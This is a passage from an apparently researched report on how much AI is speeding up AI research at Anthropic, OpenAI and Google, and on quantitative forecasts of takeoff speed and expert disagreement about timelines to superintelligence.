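Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models don't seem much wordier, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise. This reply addresses the objection about length better than the one about usefulness. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by having AI remove every line that does nothing from samples of old and new code.

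### Faster work and faster progress

AI progress speeds up by less than the research uplift, even when the uplift is measured correctly, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With no extra compute, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.77, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 would give 1.66. Both are close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's assessment. The match is encouraging, but Kwa's data end in June and METR's estimate is for October, and both depend on records from the same company.

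Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees said, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of that size would mean progress at almost 4 times the old pace, twice what METR found.

People are known to misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Participants in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR 2026). When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, its own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic staff had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken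 literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

The gap between perception and progress may not be entirely error, though. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. That researcher does get more work done, but the extra ideas probably seemed less promising, and each still has to wait for its training run.

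Choosing research ideas may be changing more slowly than carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue still had large gaps. By September it considered that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That share of the work could produce much more or much less than 26% of the progress, depending on which work it is.

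### Task lengths at OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers were running several agents at once, writing code faster and doing more experiments. OpenAI did not expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these measures of activity, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

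A follow-up in November reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

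These success rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers hand over harder tasks as models improve, the rate can stay level. If they hand over only tasks they expect AI to complete, the rate overstates how much of the whole job AI can do.

Naam compares task lengths at 80% reliability in the internal records with public extrapolations. For the same models, task lengths inferred from ECI scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolated length is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

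The 12-minute figure and the description of an intern that can do several days' work describe different things. A model may sometimes finish a task that takes days and still fail one in five 12-minute tasks. OpenAI's success rate seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at around 3 hours. If each doubling of task length halved the odds of success, the rate would have fallen to about 21%. Unreliability on short tasks therefore accounts for a large part of the gap between 12 minutes and several days.

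Some of those failures may be due to the tasks rather than the model. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible as described, and that benchmark designers would have removed such tasks. A few of them make a huge difference at 80% reliability. Suppose a model can do 6-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and each doubling of length halves its odds of success.

| Share of tasks that nobody could do as described | Task length completed 80% of the time |
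| --- | --- |
| 0% | 6 hours |
| 10% | 3 hours |
| 15% | 1.5 hours |
| 19% | 18 minutes |

At 20%, no task would be short enough, so ratios like 33 and 133 are very sensitive to the quality of the tasks. But impossible tasks can't plausibly explain everything. The model in the example should finish 89% of possible 3-hour tasks, so nearly half of the tasks would have to be impossible to bring its overall rate down to 46%. Naam is probably right that benchmarks make AI look considerably better at real research than it is, though the factor could be much smaller than 33.

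The trend in task length matters more for takeoff speed than its level. Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If this slower growth continued, automated research would arrive later than the time-horizon curve suggests. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI reports that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work during that time.

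Anthropic is missing from this comparison because it hasn't published comparable data. METR's finding of acceleration concerns Anthropic alone, so it could be right even if Naam is right about the other two companies. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic's agents might be further ahead.

### Incentives to report high or low figures

Companies decide which of these records to publish, and they have incentives to make progress look both faster and slower. Anthropic released its code figures days after filing to sell shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress was likely to impress investors. But it also had a reason to report an acceleration below a factor of 2, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company meets this threshold if capabilities improve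 twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's August risk report said AI had sped up the company's research significantly but had not doubled its speed. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

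METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold by the autumn. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

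The underlying evidence can also be weak even when no one slants it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, which lowered the company's confidence in its estimate.

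### The 15% threshold

An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 doesn't show that progress could sustain its own acceleration, since Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout. Cunningham and colleagues tested for that by putting measured values into their feedback model. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

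They set *r* at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The third term comes from Epoch AI's data on training compute and ECI scores. Multiplying effective compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) adds about 6.5 ECI points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. As a check, if efficiency triples and training compute quadruples in a year, the predicted gain is about 16 points, close to the actual trend of 15.

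The second term is the unknown one. For the product to exceed 1, this term has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, which means an additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. This is because a further point needs about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research when *r* is 1. If each point raises productivity by less than that, the next point takes longer.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any productivity gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by its release Anthropic staff had reported the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a nearly 12-fold gain. The true value is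 probably below 9%, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and people's work is only one part of research. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour alone raises research output only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

The threshold moves a lot with *r*, though.

| *r* | Research gain needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 21% | 27 times |
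| 1 | 15% | 12 times |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5 times |
| 2.1 | 7% | 3 times |

If research still triples, Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year implies an *r* of 2.1. The 9% would then be enough, as it is for any *r* above about 1.8. The other measured term could raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise ECI scores as much as more training compute does, but the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many algorithms give their full benefit only on larger computers. If so, gains in efficiency on a fixed stock of chips would add fewer points. If they added half as many, the threshold at an *r* of 1 would be 31%.

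Later data from 2026 raise the estimate only if the staff polls are accurate. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored about 21 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold rise in productivity over 21 points is about 12% per point, still below 15%. The internal model in the October poll was presumably stronger than Fable 5, which would lower the figure further. METR's assessment gives a much lower figure. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, and the parallelisation penalty λ is 0.6, research input rose about 2.4-fold, or 4% per point.

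These figures are averages since early 2025, but the threshold applies to the next ECI point, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. Reported productivity tripled between the spring survey and the October poll. If Anthropic's ECI scores kept rising at about 22 points a year, they rose about 11 points in that time, so reported productivity grew 10% per point. That is just below the 10.3% needed if *r* is 1.5, and well below the 15% needed if *r* is 1. This is weak evidence because the two polls asked different questions.

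Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. In that case, the pace would keep rising only while the company added people and chips, or while each new model helped research by a larger margin than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using spending as another way to track the missing term. Older Epoch AI estimates imply that a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI workers of the old quality. The gain's effect on total research is that percentage multiplied by AI workers' share of research spending. With *r* at 1, the compute that runs AI researchers would have to take up about half of a company's research budget at the high end of that range, and all of it at the low end. In September, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share. It may be rising quickly, since Udinmwen reports that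 OpenAI's heaviest users now run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents.

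## Forecasts of takeoff speed

To forecast the date or speed of takeoff from an estimate of *r*, a forecaster also has to judge when AI will take over AI research, how much it will speed up research at that point, and how far software can still improve. Forecasting models combine these judgments with whatever data exist. Some cover only the period after full automation, while others also estimate when that period will begin.

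### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought published a simulation that starts on the day an AI company fully automates its research. The company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips stays the same.

Software then doubles repeatedly. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers. They estimate that software has recently doubled every 3 months by this measure. If full automation makes progress 8 times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The length of later doublings depends on *r*, which falls steadily and reaches zero when software can improve no further.

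Each run of the simulation draws four inputs at random, and the results are measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Chips and software each contributed about half of that progress. Chips no longer improve in the simulation, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
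| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

GPT-2 came out roughly three years before the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think progress could be more than 10 times as fast over a full year, but not 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

### What moves the result most

The next table shows how each input affects progress in the first year after full automation, according to Davidson and Houlden's equations. One input changes at a time while the others stay at their medians. With all four inputs at their medians, the equations give 4.4 years of progress in that year.

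| Input | Range (median) | Years of progress at the low end | Years of progress at the high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times (8) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress | 6 to 16 (11) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

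*r* matters most, especially at the high end of its range, where software reaches its limit in about eight months. The initial speed-up matters second most. The distance to the limit, which Davidson and Houlden consider their most uncertain input, matters much less in the first year.

Most of the 4.4 years comes from the initial jump rather than from acceleration. If *r* stayed at exactly 1, software that improved 8 times as fast would still deliver four years of progress in a year. The 57% therefore largely reflects a judgment about how much 900 times the labour would help at the start. Ten years of progress in one year, however, usually requires a long acceleration, with a high *r* and a distant limit.

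The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. When five AI researchers were asked directly about the effect of such systems, their answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates for each source of the gain implied a factor of 28. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. The economic model assumes that more labour always helps, so 900 times the labour multiplies research input by 30. With the slightly stronger bottleneck described earlier (a ρ of −0.2), the input rises only 10 times.

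For *r*, they start from the estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and quantify corrections like those of Eth and Davidson. New abilities raise the estimate to 2.8, and improvements made after pretraining raise it to 4. Fixed compute for experiments lowers it to 3, and the lack of ever larger computers lowers it to 1.7. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for easy improvements that will be gone by 2030.

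The correction for larger computers uses data on how much faster efficiency grew when researchers had them. The other corrections are based mostly on judgment, and any of the larger corrections could determine whether the estimate is above or below 1. Without the correction for new abilities, for example, the estimate would be below 1.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. In one, the company uses part of each software gain to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years' progress in one year is 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. This variant begins earlier, when more improvements remain, so it uses a higher *r* and a more distant limit.

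### The AI Futures Model

Most of the debate about dates concerns the period before full automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also covers the period after it. The project's forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario.

Their model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. In the second, AI matches the best human researcher's judgment, or "research taste", in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI then fully automates AI research, and in the third stage it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human at virtually every cognitive task is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

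Research judgment matters so much in this model because compute limits experiments. Once AI writes code almost for free, more code helps little. An acceleration driven by judgment alone depends on whether AI's judgment improves faster than good ideas get harder to find.

With Lifland's median inputs, if judgment were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. A fast takeoff doesn't require this acceleration, because growth in compute and further progress in coding also help. The model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in under three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

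The time horizons come from METR's tests, but the horizon at which AI could replace a coding staff is a guess. To estimate how fast research judgment improves, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on other measures. They say data support only some of the inputs and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The forecast's history shows how much an assumption about returns can matter. With median inputs, the model used for AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031. About two years of that delay arose because the new model gives AI a smaller effect on research before full automation. The old model in effect assumed that software never gets harder to improve, and a bug exaggerated how much intermediate systems helped. Counting compute for experiments added roughly another year. The forecasters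 say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in response to new evidence. In a later update that year, the AI Futures Project added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) as alternatives to time horizons.

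The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift was only 1.2, reaching 20 would take 33 months, so even a large error in the starting value adds only a year. With a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of ten months instead of five would add 21 months.

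In the same update, the forecasters began to simulate the training runs needed to put software improvements to use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Ord's generation time describes the delay these runs cause. The forecasters' dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention or a deliberate slowdown.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. Depending on that parameter, the Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 or 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

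As in Tadepalli's example, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and no task can replace another. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks, research labour grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which reaches 100 when AI does 99%. AI's share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4 and 67 times as much effective compute.

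Kwa assumes that extra labour has a weak effect on the speed of software progress. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, 100 times the labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If the stock of chips is fixed, *r* is about 0.3, which is too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Even so, AI's share of research tasks reaches 99% in 2032 in the median simulation, and in most simulations software is between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035.

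Growing compute could make AI extremely capable within a decade even if *r* is far below 1. Kwa assumes that a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and finds that this growth contributes more to research output than labour does.

The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly software gets harder to improve (β) and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Even a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034, and it would fall after 2036 only if both inputs were high. Kwa drew on published estimates of compute growth but calls the inputs in general "basically educated guesses". The model covers the period leading up to automated research. Takeoff could be faster than the model's forecast if AI's research judgment became far better than any person's.

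### A little automation outside software

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek simulated a wider feedback loop, using their theory of technologies that improve one another. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, their model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

Such a small share can matter because software alone may already be close to the threshold. Returns to chip research have been far higher, so a modest contribution from AI there could be enough to reach it. The estimates of returns come from historical data, while the two automation shares are hypothetical.

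Like the Jones law, the equations must fail before growth becomes infinite, and they give little information about how long it takes to design chips and build factories. The simulation is better evidence that models limited to software can miss an acceleration than evidence of when one would happen.

### Where experts disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, superintelligence had seemed to Patel at least most of a decade away. Two reasons for the change are AI's rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check and METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up.

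Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

Erdil's view has also become less conservative. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in an April 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, that very intelligent AI would be only one of many changes behind an economic transformation. They said the Industrial Revolution needed new forms of farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. If AI research is like that, automating the thinking won't be enough.

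Forecasters also disagree about which abilities are hard. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's and Matthew Barnett's timelines were about 20 years apart because they disagreed on whether acting independently in the world is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Someone who thinks it is will see AI's mathematical results as progress on the easier problem.

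In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the predicted change. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI research also needs those abilities. Kokotajlo regards learning on the job and learning from few examples as the most plausible weaknesses of current methods, but thinks scaled-up versions of today's systems might automate nearly all AI research without these abilities.

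Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff speeds* made a well-known case for a slow takeoff, now also sees a substantial chance of a very early one. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

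Surveys add little to these individual views. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task without help, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a set year or the year by which it would reach a set probability. As the AI Futures Project argues, this suggests that most respondents hadn't thought much about the question. They also answered before AI had contributed noticeably to AI research.

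### The forecasts against events in 2026

As of 2026, no company had reached full automation, so there was no way to test what the models imply about the period after it. Their implications for earlier stages can be checked, although most of the data come from one company.

Kwa's model does reasonably well. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and later estimated that Anthropic's research uplift in June was about 2.5, which in the model means AI could do 60% of tasks. AI's share grew at about the pace that Kwa's middle values imply if it was 50% in January, and about twice as fast if it was 37.5%, the middle of the range. The test is weak because Kwa inferred the June figure from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged, and Anthropic may be ahead of other companies. Kwa had also noted that testing the model on earlier years probably wasn't feasible,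 since AI had automated very little research before 2025.

If the five years in Davidson and Houlden's gradual variant began when they published it, its median boost to software progress would be nearly threefold by October 2026. METR's assessment implied that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of normal progress, AI had made software progress about 2.4 times as fast, which is slightly below the simulation's path.

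The AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with actual events and estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Coding automation was the main development of early 2026, as in the scenario. But China didn't consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026 as it did in the scenario, and AI companies' security lagged behind the level the scenario described.

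The forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. But the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising as fast as before through June 2026. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model originally put human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

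Some evidence from 2026 supports forecasts with longer timelines. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably has grown more slowly than benchmark trends implied. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding test. Forecasts based on benchmarks may therefore predict automated coding too early. The methods based on uplift and revenue partly avoid this problem.

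### Precision and guesswork

Critics of these models object that a probability such as 57% mostly reflects the ranges the modelers chose, even though it looks like a measurement. A forecaster who sets enough inputs by hand can produce a curve for almost any view of the future. A model with fewer inputs is easier to check, but its forecasts can also be overconfident, because its ranges don't account for the chance that the equations are wrong.

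The forecasters accept much of this. Davidson and Houlden warn of "garbage in, garbage out", say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, and let people enter their own values on a website. Kwa built the eight-parameter model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on its exact dates. Lifland adds years to the AI Futures Model's forecast of when coding will be automated, to allow for unknown mistakes. He did the same with the AI 2027 model, and that turned out to be wise.

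They also argue that forecasting without a model is worse, because the forecaster still has to weigh the same considerations but nobody else can see how. The AI Futures Project also judges that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland similarly defends detailed scenarios. He argues that vague predictions are more likely to be true, but specific ones let people work through what might happen, even if any one of them is unlikely.

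Stating a model's assumptions explicitly makes errors easier to find, which is a good reason to build models but a weaker reason to trust their probabilities. For example, the error about diminishing returns in the AI 2027 model was found because the model made that assumption explicit. When methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting some of those inputs. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

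Varying the inputs to a single model also understates the uncertainty, because models differ from each other. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software progress speeds up after full automation with a fixed stock of chips. In the AI Futures Model, the chance that improving research judgment alone would produce an acceleration is 38%. The two conditions aren't identical, but both concern whether AI researchers can improve fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research without more chips. Much of the gap comes from whether the forecasters extrapolate algorithmic efficiency or the quality of research decisions. Kokotajlo expected little evidence on takeoff speed in 2026 and thought that, for the time being, disputes about how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.
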